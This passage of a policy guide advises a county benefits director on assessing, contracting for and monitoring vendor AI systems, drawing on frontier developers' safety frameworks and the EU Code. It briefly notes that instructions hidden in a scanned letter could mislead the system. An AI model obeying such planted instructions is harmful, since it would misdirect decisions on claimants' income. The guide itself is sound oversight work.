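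The initial decision also needs an expiry date. Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of an AI assessment framework from a US policy organisation, calls for a yearly reassessment of "substantial-risk" systems. It also calls for a new, full assessment immediately after any of five events:

- an update changes the system's core functions, the way it learns or its decision logic;
- the agency applies the system to new uses or new groups of people;
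- unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance come to light;
- someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem;
- the relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

Under the appendix, the vendor returns to carry out the new assessment. That saves money, but an overseer who wanted an independent view the first time has the same reasons to want one now. More helpfully, the appendix treats an AI feature added to existing software as a new deployment. An office that never decided to buy an AI system may find that its document software has begun summarising claimants' medical letters.

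### Classifying the county's system

The director can now ask the two questions about the benefits system. None of the rules above binds a county office in the United States, but the director can use them for comparison. The table shows the system alongside another tool the vendor might offer, an assistant that drafts emails between staff.

| Criterion | Benefits recommendations | Drafting internal emails |
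|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Lost income; repayment may come after an eviction | Confusion or embarrassment; a second email fixes it |
| Sensitive data | Income, household and sometimes health records | Little, if staff keep claim files out of it |
| Autonomy | A caseworker decides, but may follow the advice by habit | The sender reads each draft |
| Scale and vulnerability | 48,000 claims a year, many from people with few savings | A few dozen employees |
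| Ability to contest | Appeals exist, but claimants may not know that software was involved | A colleague can reply |
| Existing oversight | Nobody outside the vendor has tested the product | Ordinary supervision |

The director first establishes what part the system plays in the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives a nearly identical example of a system the directive covers, one that reviews applications for benefits and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The directive applies even though the officer decides. The American definition is narrower because the recommendation has to be a principal basis for the decision. If caseworkers nearly always follow the recommendation, a vendor would have a weak argument that it is only one input.

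A Canadian department might rate the system's potential harm at level II, where effects are likely to be reversible and short-term, or at level III, where they can be difficult to reverse. The director does not need to decide between them, because the system needs evaluation either way. Both levels require a review by at least one expert, and the Canadian guide recommends choosing an expert from outside the department.

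Whether the evaluator must be independent depends on who else could do the job. The vendor profits from the sale, the office's staff lack the expertise, and any outside evaluation of the developer's model probably concerned dangers such as cyberattacks rather than this use. The director should therefore call for an outside assessment before the system handles its first live claim, and allow one to three months for it in the purchase timetable. The email assistant does not need an outside assessment, but the director should write down why.

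### Where risk tiers go wrong

Some critics of sorting systems into tiers by use in this way say it may lead to costly assessments of harmless systems, while others say it may miss ordinary-looking systems that hurt people.

The complaint about harmless systems is partly justified. Canada's scope includes software that merely presents information from several sources to an officer, so even a modest data-matching tool can require a department to answer 106 questions, including those on how it manages the risks. Assessment also takes time, and if the county's claimants now wait months for a decision, each month spent assessing a good system prolongs the wait. But the heavier duties don't follow automatically. A Canadian system at level I needs no peer review, and an American official can rebut the presumption in writing. Some sorting is also unavoidable. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites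 a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, and there are far too few assessors to examine all of those uses.

The complaint about missed harms is more serious, and Canada's published rules show how it could happen. Departments score their own systems, and they are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its vendor's product may therefore get a lower score than one that has investigated. Promised safeguards can also lower the score. A system with 48 of the 169 risk points scores 28%, which is level II. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves about 41 points, or 24%, which is level I. Level I systems have no peer reviewer, whose first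 task would be to check the questionnaire.

Rules about scope can also leave out harmful software. Canada's directive excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, because they do not replace anyone's judgment. A program that compares each claimant's income with a legal limit could fall outside the directive, even though it would wrongly refuse people every day if someone forgot to update the limit.

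Familiar labels such as "drafting" hide risks in a similar way. Drafting is usually harmless when colleagues write to each other. But if the county uses the same assistant for letters that tell claimants how long they have to appeal, a family can lose its benefits because of one wrong date. The director should treat these letters as a separate use and judge it by how an error would affect the person who receives the letter.

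Because of these weaknesses, the county should change how it fills in the form, but it should keep the tiers. The director can give an unknown answer the highest score instead of the lowest, which also gives the vendor a reason to supply the missing information. Promised safeguards should not count until someone has seen them work. A person from outside the buying team should also recheck a few of the uses rated harmless, since nobody else is likely to look at them again. A benefits manager from a neighbouring county could do this in an afternoon, and would know what happens to a family when a letter gives the wrong date.

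## Asking the vendor for evidence and acting on refusals

The county's benefits system needs an outside assessment no matter what evidence its vendor provides, but the director should still question the vendor first. An assessor can use the answers to decide where to look, and the county may decide not to buy the system if the answers are bad. For a lower-stakes use, such as a chatbot that explains office procedures, the director may be able to decide from the answers whether to call an assessor.

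### Seven requests

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a form with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them. Seven requests are enough for an overseer with no training in AI. In the table, the words in quotation marks come from the completed forms, and the other answers are invented for the county.

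| Request | Good answer | Weak answer | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Product version, model name and version, and installation date | The product updates "frequently" | The vendor won't name the model |
| Intended and excluded uses | Recommends decisions on new income-based claims; not for disability claims or appeals | A brochure line about supporting benefits administration, with no limits | No excluded uses at all |
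| Test results on comparable cases | Wrong recommendations on 2,000 past claims from a similar county, by type of claim | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | The name of a measure without a number |
| Known failures | Misreads about one handwritten payslip in 20, so staff should check those | Results "totally depend on the use case" | A blank, or a claim that there are none |
| Incident history | Dated list with people affected, cause and repair, or a signed statement that there were none in a stated period | A statement that there were no major incidents, without saying what counts as major | Refusal to discuss other customers, even without naming them |
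| Notice of changes | Written notice 30 days ahead, with new test results | Release notes somewhere on a website | Updates arrive unannounced |
| Permission for outside testing | Written consent to an assessor of the county's choice, who reports to the county | Consent if the vendor can edit the report | Licence terms that forbid testing |

The director can check several of these answers without an expert. The version the vendor reports should match the one on the product's settings page, and two or three other customers can say whether the incident list leaves out anything they remember. Kuehnert and colleagues treat an evaluation as a dataset plus a measure, so a test result of "90%" is incomplete on its own. The director should also ask whose claims the vendor used, how many there were, and who decided which recommendations were correct.

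Vendors answered most fully on what their product is for, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. On performance, 21 forms contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure but gave no figure. Some vendors instead reported benefits to the buyer, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. Time saved is not evidence of accuracy, because an office can also save time while wrongly refusing valid claims.

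Some weak answers sound official. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a municipality's impact assessment for Avola, a product that automates legal rules. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but doesn't describe them, so an ombudsman handling a citizen's complaint couldn't use it to judge the software. A vendor may say that its system "has been audited". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, warns that an audit can meet a standard and still lend credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit could comply without fully assessing bias. The director should ask for the audit report and check which version of the system and which use it covers.

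A weak answer deserves one specific follow-up question before the director counts it as a refusal. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest asking what those reviews involve. It also helps to ask someone other than the sales representative. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance method for expert assessors, with separate interview questions for each group involved with a system, including its developers and end users. A director could borrow this idea by asking to speak to the engineer who ran the tests.

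### A good figure that leaves out the alarms

Even a truthful test result can omit what an overseer needs to know. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The poor results may have been partly due to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics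 often suspect an infection already, so a model can appear to predict what the staff have noticed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as their source for those figures. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using scores the model produced in live use. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the vendor's claim held up. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters, and the new version did better on every measure at every site.

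However, a hospital board can't work out from the AUROC how many false alarms its nurses will face. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. Across the sites, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The figure was 13% at the University of Michigan, where 1,000 encounters would include about 41 sepsis cases. The alarm would catch 25 of them, miss 16, and go off for about 163 patients without sepsis.

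The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the share caught falls to about 42%.

The score cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to validate the model locally. Every site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so their results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

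The exact version matters here too. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A board in the second group could be reassured by the 2026 results even though they are for a different model from the one its organisation uses.

### What silence proves

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for treating silence as bad news. Suppose that vendors' products have true test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers can verify any published score, and that they pay $1,000 for each point they expect. If every vendor stays silent, buyers expect the average score and pay $50,000. A vendor with a score of 80 can earn $30,000 more by publishing, and every other vendor above 50 can also gain by publishing. Once those vendors publish, buyers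 know that the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50, and pay only $25,000 for those products. Vendors above 25 then do better by publishing, and the process repeats until only the vendor with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

The result changes if publishing costs something, such as legal fees or business lost to a competitor who learns from the disclosure. Let *c* be that cost in thousands of dollars, and let *t* be the score at which a vendor is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing earns that vendor *t* − *c*, while staying silent earns it the average of the silent products, *t*/2. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*.

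If publishing costs $10,000, only vendors whose products score below 20 stay silent, so silence is a strong warning. At $30,000, all vendors with products scoring below 60 stay silent, including some whose products are fair. At $50,000 or more, no vendor publishes, so the buyer learns nothing from silence.

The argument also holds only if the vendor has results to publish and buyers penalise silence, and either condition can fail. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case described in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), plaintiffs sought records of accuracy and bias testing from Idaho's health department and learned that it had never done any. Buyers may also not care whether a vendor publishes results. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that what mattered was how a product solves the problem, regardless of the technicalities. If many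 customers think so, a vendor with excellent results has little reason to publish them. The 21 forms without performance results are therefore poor evidence that the products were bad.

### Reasons for secrecy

The vendors in those interviews worried most about competitors. Public records laws can require a government office to release what a vendor sends it, and one vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Another would not write down its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were more worried about this.

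Security can be a fair reason for a vendor to withhold evidence, since a precise account of how a benefits system spots false claims would help people who file them. Secrecy also protects tests, because a developer that has the test cases can tune its system to them and raise the score without improving anything else. The vendor can still release the score without the cases, and the county has the same reason to keep its own test claims from the vendor.

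These concerns mostly apply to methods, while the seven requests mostly ask for results. A competitor can't rebuild a product from knowing that it misreads one handwritten payslip in 20. If the evidence is sensitive, the vendor can show it to an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement, and the assessor can give the county a conclusion without revealing the secrets. Illinois has chosen a similar compromise for its audits of large developers, who may require the auditor to read documents on their premises. Under a confidentiality agreement, the director has to trust the assessor's conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. The assessor's access may also be too limited to support a conclusion, so the assessor should have a say in its terms.

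A vendor that builds on another firm's model may not know what data the model was trained on. It can still run 1,000 past claims through its own product and count the errors, so not knowing about the model doesn't excuse a missing test result.

The director can consult public comparisons of what developers disclose about the model itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) continues a series that began in October 2023, when researchers scored 10 companies on 100 indicators and let them contest the scores. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports, some with information they had not published before. This is modest evidence that developers disclose more when someone asks in a standard form and publishes the comparison. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and includes evaluation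 and safety among its six categories. Both indices can help the director start looking for documents, but a benefits product from a small vendor is unlikely to appear in either. They also record disclosure, so a developer could score well by openly reporting poor results.

### Asking twice

A vendor may have innocent reasons for refusing to share test results that will become public, so the director should ask again in a way that removes those reasons. In an invented case, the director asks 100 vendors for results that will become public, and 30 of them sell a product with a serious fault. Of those 30, 20 refuse, and so do 40 of the 70 whose products are sound. A third of the vendors who refuse therefore have a faulty product, hardly more than the 30% among all the vendors.

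The director then offers confidentiality to the 60 vendors who refused. Of the 40 with sound products, 36 now answer, because they were only worried about competitors. Of the 20 with faulty products, 8 answer and 12 refuse again. Of the 16 vendors who still refuse, 12 (75%) have a faulty product.

The written trigger can be short. If a vendor does not answer a request within ten working days, the director repeats it with an offer of confidentiality. If the vendor then refuses or gives no usable answer within another ten working days, the director calls for an outside assessment. If the county has not yet bought the system, it should also wait for the assessor's report before signing. The ten-day limits are suggestions, but it is important to set limits before sending the first request.

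A second refusal means little unless the offer is believable. A county may be unable to promise to keep a document in its own files secret, so its lawyer should check the public records law before the county makes the offer. If the law allows, the vendor could instead give the evidence directly to an assessor or present it at a meeting.

An honest vendor may still refuse twice, perhaps because its lawyer is cautious or because it never ran a test. Two refusals are still a reasonable trigger for an assessment, because the director lacks evidence about a system that affects people's income and an assessment can supply it. The director should not tell colleagues that the refusal proves a fault. The county can skip the second letter for the email assistant, which needs no assessment anyway.

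Refusing to allow outside testing differs from other refusals because it blocks the remedy for them. If the vendor refuses twice before the contract is signed, the county should treat that as a reason to buy elsewhere. If the county has already signed, its lawyer should check whether the licence really forbids a customer from having its own installation tested.

### What Michigan could not get from its system

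Michigan looked for evidence about its automated unemployment insurance system after the system had caused harm. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) records that the state hired contractors to replace the 30-year-old mainframe that ran its unemployment insurance. The new system, MiDAS, started in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases, then sent multiple-choice questionnaires to the online accounts of people it flagged for possible fraud.

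According to Gilman, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years without any human involvement, and demanded money back. *Barriers to Evidence* reports that the state's auditor general later reviewed over 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no fraud. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit, after agreeing to suspend automated fraud findings and review past cases individually. A class action under the state constitution ended in 2024, more than ten years after the system started, with $20 million for about 3,000 claimants.

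Escher, Banovic and Green describe how later audits suffered because the agency depended on FAST Enterprises for the data the auditor general wanted. The auditor general's authority over the agency was of limited use when the vendor controlled that data.

The Michigan Compiled Laws' *Section 18.1470 Procurement Contract for Services* (2019) requires state service contracts made since 2013 to let the department audit the vendor's compliance. The vendor must also open its financial and accounting records to the auditor general until three years after the contract ends. Those records could show what the state paid for a fraud detector, but probably not why a particular claimant was accused of fraud. In 2021 more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the source code and algorithms of MiDAS, but it died in committee, according to The Markup's *It takes a small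 miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

In *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a response to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that an ageing system and "vendor dependence" had also slowed necessary changes. It described a sequencing error that a system developer introduced in April 2020. For more than six weeks, the system could make a first payment on the day someone filed a claim, before the fraud-checking software had screened the claim. In November 2022, the agency chose a new contractor to replace MiDAS.

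Hawaii, which is also replacing its unemployment system, has an outside firm review the project while the work is under way. State law requires the chief information officer to send the firm's reports to the legislature within 10 days of receiving them (Hawaii Office of Enterprise Technology Services, 2026). The firm, Public Consulting Group (2026), noted in its April report that the state had received the revised master test plan in early April, though it was due in December. The firm received the plan on 1 May. Legislators learned of the delay while the state could still press the vendor for an explanation, although a late test plan proves nothing about the software.

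### Contract clauses that secure the evidence

A county has most influence over a vendor before it signs. Afterwards, leaving can be hard, because unemployment vendors often supply proprietary systems that tie the state to them for support and maintenance, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren points out. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to negotiate monitoring and reassessment duties into vendor contracts, and at least to discuss how they will get data throughout the system's life. For the benefits system, the contract should include the following clauses:

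- **Version and changes.** The contract names the installed product and model versions, and the vendor gives written notice before changing either.
- **Test results.** The vendor delivers results on agreed types of claim, with the number of cases and the method. In *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions* (2024), a supplier of municipal software said it analysed its code in-house but did not share the results. The study recommends writing such analysis into the contract.
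- **Outside testing.** An assessor of the county's choice may test the system and report to the county without the vendor's approval. The vendor promises not to sue the assessor or cut off access for it, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk both.
- **Decision records.** For each claim, the system saves the input, the recommendation, the version and the time, in a format the county can export and read without the vendor's help.
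- **Auditors' questions.** The vendor answers the county's auditor directly, within a fixed number of days, and this duty lasts for three years after the contract ends.
- **Incidents elsewhere.** The vendor reports serious faults that any customer finds in the same product, without having to name the customer.
- **Subcontractors.** The vendor obtains the same commitments from the companies it relies on, or lists in writing those it could not obtain.
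- **Remedy.** The county may withhold payment, and eventually leave without penalty, if the vendor does not deliver the evidence.

The decision records deserve the most effort because they let the county investigate even if the vendor is unhelpful or out of business. If each MiDAS accusation had come with a readable record of the data behind it, auditors could have examined a sample without waiting for the developer.

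A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one county. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and a clause that many of them request is harder to dismiss than a single director's letter. Vendors will probably resist the clause on subcontractors most, since a small vendor has little influence over a large AI developer. The vendor's written list of what it could not obtain is still useful, because an assessor can start with those gaps.

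## Noticing that the system has changed or become more capable

If the county obtained the contract clauses it wanted, the vendor must give written notice before it changes the product or the model inside it. The director still has to decide which notices matter and detect unannounced changes. An assessor's finding applies only within its evaluation boundary, and an update can take the system outside that boundary even if it improves the system.

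One reason is that an improved system can make different errors. Suppose the benefits system makes 40 wrong recommendations a month, 30 of them on handwritten payslips. An assessor has warned the office about payslips, so caseworkers check those claims closely and catch 27 of the 30. They miss the other ten errors, so 13 reach claimants. The vendor then installs a more capable model that reads handwriting perfectly but misapplies the rules for parents who share custody. It makes only 20 errors a month, but the caseworkers still focus on payslips and catch two, so 18 reach claimants.

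A gain in ability can also remove the reason for a favourable finding. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts the risk of a model that has reached none of its danger levels, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. That argument fails once the model acquires those capabilities. Likewise, an assessor of the county's system might not have tested whether instructions hidden in a scanned letter could mislead it, because the old model couldn't read scanned letters. If the new model can read them, nobody has tested for that danger.

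### A new model, new tools or a new use

When the vendor installs a new model, or the developer trains the existing one further without changing its name, every earlier measurement of the system's outputs is in doubt. Findings about the vendor's procedures, such as who tests an update before release, may still hold.

New tools or permissions can make the same model more dangerous. If the vendor lets the system stop payments by itself, its recommendations may be as accurate as before, but a wrong one now takes effect before any caseworker sees it. The assessor's accuracy figures would still be useful, but the assessor would also need to examine what the system can now do, what limits it, and how quickly staff can reverse its actions.

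Staff can start using a system for something new without any change to the software. Caseworkers who find it helpful on income-based claims might start pasting in disability claims, which the vendor excluded. The vendor can't give notice of a change made by the office's own staff, so the director has to ask staff regularly what they use the system for. The director should then judge any new use by its consequences, as with any system the office is about to start using.

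A single update can combine all of these changes, and recording them separately helps. An assessor who knows that only the permissions have changed can skip the accuracy tests and charge less.

### When the European Code requires another look

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has two levels of reassessment for the most capable models. Under Measure 1.2, a company that signs the Code runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it must describe and justify in its safety framework. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of computing used in training, wider access for users, more computing for each answer, or new tools. The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards, so they don't require external evaluators. The company may have to widen its tests or begin a full assessment, depending on the results and on what it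 learns from incidents and from monitoring models in use.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Measure 7.6 sets out when a company must redo this work after release. The company has to update its Model Report, in which it justifies to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

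- a condition that the company listed in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing for each answer;
- its use, or the way companies build it into systems, has changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or have materially improved the methods for testing models.

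In the last example, the model has not changed. A two-year-old assessment can still be out of date because assessors have since learned to look for a fault that nobody knew about then.

If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. If a new assessment is needed for another reason, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it after learning of that reason. A company must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same. In its contract, the county can similarly require test results before any planned update and within a fixed period after an unplanned change.

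The county may never see the European reports. The AI Office receives an update within five business days of the company confirming it, but the company has to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the systemic risk.

Appendix 2.2 sets the test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Passing it can excuse a company from external evaluation, six-monthly updates and publishing a summary. For each risk, the company must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Suppose the reference model scores 60, 72 and 41 on three benchmarks, and the new model scores 58, 72 and 47. The new model fails because of the third score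 unless the company can show that the gain is minor and adds no material risk.

Small gains could add up under this test. A model that has been through the full assessment can serve as a reference model once the AI Office has its report, so ten successive versions could each gain one point and still look similar to the one before. The Code calls for a wide safety margin and lets companies ignore only gains that don't materially raise the risk, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. An overseer can avoid it by always comparing a new version with the one the assessor examined, rather than with the previous version.

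### The thresholds that developers set

The largest developers have their own rules for when a gain in ability calls for more testing. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses "leading indicators", which are general benchmark results that tend to rise before a dangerous capability appears. Microsoft tests its most advanced models in six areas: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; software engineering; and autonomy, planning and tool use. It runs the tests at several stages of training, before release, and at least every six months. It also runs them after fine-tuning (further training) that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

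A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which Microsoft rates it low, medium, high or critical on five dangers, including help with weapons and loss of human control. A released model gets another deep assessment if something materially changes its risk, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

Google checks later versions of a model for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". If it finds them and believes they could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable, it may have to repeat its full capability assessment. It also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that it has warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. That may be sensible for experts who have misjudged the distance,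 but a lay overseer should not do the same without outside advice, because changing the threshold is also a way to explain away an unwelcome result.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers new frontier models, significant new features that mean an existing safety report no longer reasonably applies, and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable.

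In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its unreleased model Astra. It had rated earlier models High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model can, without human direction, find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI acted on the possibility three weeks before it was sure, which is a good example for any overseer setting triggers for an assessment.

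The rules also change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and would revise the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A change can matter to a customer without meeting this threshold. If the county's vendor replaces a small, old model with a mid-range new one, the system may become far more capable, but the developer has no reason to publish a new analysis because it has already analysed a stronger model.

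Outsiders also have difficulty telling when a company has crossed one of these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The study assessed the companies' written frameworks, not their practices, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. But Anthropic still says in its 2026 policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

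### Rules for products that change after approval

Makers of medical devices had this problem before most buyers of AI did. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its device application. For an AI device, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a scan-reading tool might plan to retrain it on images from another make of scanner. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Any other change requires a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

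The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Such a system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with the same user. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. These rules do not yet apply, and they would not bind a county in the United States.

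Both rules require another review only for unplanned changes, so it matters a great deal who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a benefits system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can approve its own list of future changes.

The county can attach a change plan to its contract and have the outside assessor review it. The plan might allow the vendor to update the income limits every January after testing 50 sample claims, and to fix display faults without any test. It would exclude a new language model, a new type of claim and any new power to act without a caseworker. The vendor can then make routine updates quickly, and the director doesn't have to work out whether a change is "substantial" on the day the notice arrives.

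### What an overseer can see

The director can start with the release notes, but vendors write them for the product's users and may describe a new model only as "improved accuracy". For every update, the director should also ask the vendor the same three questions: has the model changed, can the system reach any new data or take any new action, and what did the vendor test? Microsoft says it shares performance information and suggested tests with companies that build its models into products. A vendor that uses a Microsoft model can pass these on, and the director can ask other vendors whether their model's developer supplies something similar.

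A version name is useful only if it refers to one fixed model. Some developers offer a dated name for a particular version and a general name that always points to the newest one. If the vendor's software uses the general name, the model can change without the vendor changing anything. The contract should therefore require the dated name where one exists. Even then, the model can become more capable under the same name if it is set to work longer on each answer.

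The county usually has its own record of new permissions. Someone in the IT department may have to approve the system's access to the payments database or the office's email, and the director can ask for a copy of every such request.

Public test results show how much AI ability can increase during one contract. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took 13 months, little more than a third of a three-year contract. A vendor's system could have gained much of this ability in a single update if the vendor switched models, but would have gained none of it if the vendor kept the old one.

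### Rerunning saved claims

An overseer can detect many unannounced changes by giving the system the same cases again. The county's director can do this with just a set of old claims and someone to enter them, without access to the model.

The office picks 200 past claims whose correct outcomes are settled, including plenty of difficult ones, and removes the names. It runs them through the version the assessor examined and saves the recommendations. It repeats the run every month and after every notice of a change. The vendor should not see the set. The office also has to give the system the benefit rules that were in force when each claim arose, or a change in the law will look like a change in the software.

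Suppose the assessed version got 190 of the 200 claims right and a later run gets 178 right. The table shows how the results for individual claims changed.

| | Right in the later run | Wrong in the later run |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the first run | 172 | 18 |
| Wrong in the first run | 6 | 4 |

The 176 claims in which nothing changed can't show whether the system has become better or worse. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results of this kind, uses only the 24 that moved. If the system's overall accuracy were the same as before, each of these would be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

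(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

A statistic of 6.0 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.014, which means chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for 24 coin tosses gives about 2.3%. Either figure is good reason to suspect the system has become worse on these claims. Running the test every month will produce more false alarms than running it once, so the director needs to set a threshold that allows for this.

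The office deliberately chose hard claims for the test, so the drop from 95% to 89% can't be assumed to hold for all 4,000 of the county's monthly claims. The test also doesn't show what caused the drop. The developer may have changed the model, or the vendor may have rewritten the model's instructions or broken the link to the table of income limits. The director can ask the vendor which of these happened, and should keep both sets of outputs for an assessor.

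McNemar's test can also miss the kind of change described at the start of this section. If 12 claims become wrong and 12 others become right, the statistic is zero, although 24 recommendations have changed and the caseworkers may now be checking the wrong things. The director should also count all the changed recommendations, including those that were wrong both times but in different ways. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the office should run the set several times at the start to see how much variation is normal. If three recommendations usually differ between runs and 24 differ this month, something has probably changed, even if the score is the same.

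To check for new abilities, the office can add ten tasks that the assessed version refused or failed, such as deciding a disability claim or reading a scanned letter, because the old claims don't test for these. If the system now completes six of them, its abilities or its limits have changed, and the assessor should know. A set of 200 claims will also miss small faults. If an update makes one more claim in 100 go wrong, the set should contain only about two extra errors, too few to distinguish from chance.

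### What a benchmark gain is worth

A vendor may object, with good reason, that public benchmarks have little to do with benefit claims. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, how people prompt it, and the tools and other systems connected to it. The same model can therefore perform very differently in two products. Freelance projects differ a good deal from applying a county's income rules. Microsoft excludes tests of particular applications, such as predicting financial markets, from its leading indicators, and leaves risks that depend heavily on how a model is used to its wider governance programme.

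Microsoft uses benchmark scores to decide which models deserve a closer look, and doesn't treat a high score as proof of danger. It considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign until more direct tests mature. The county can use public results in the same way. A large gain should prompt the director to ask whether the vendor has changed models and, if so, to rerun the saved claims. The rerun takes a few hours of staff time and gives evidence about the county's own use. A public benchmark gain alone is too weak a reason to pay for an outside assessment.

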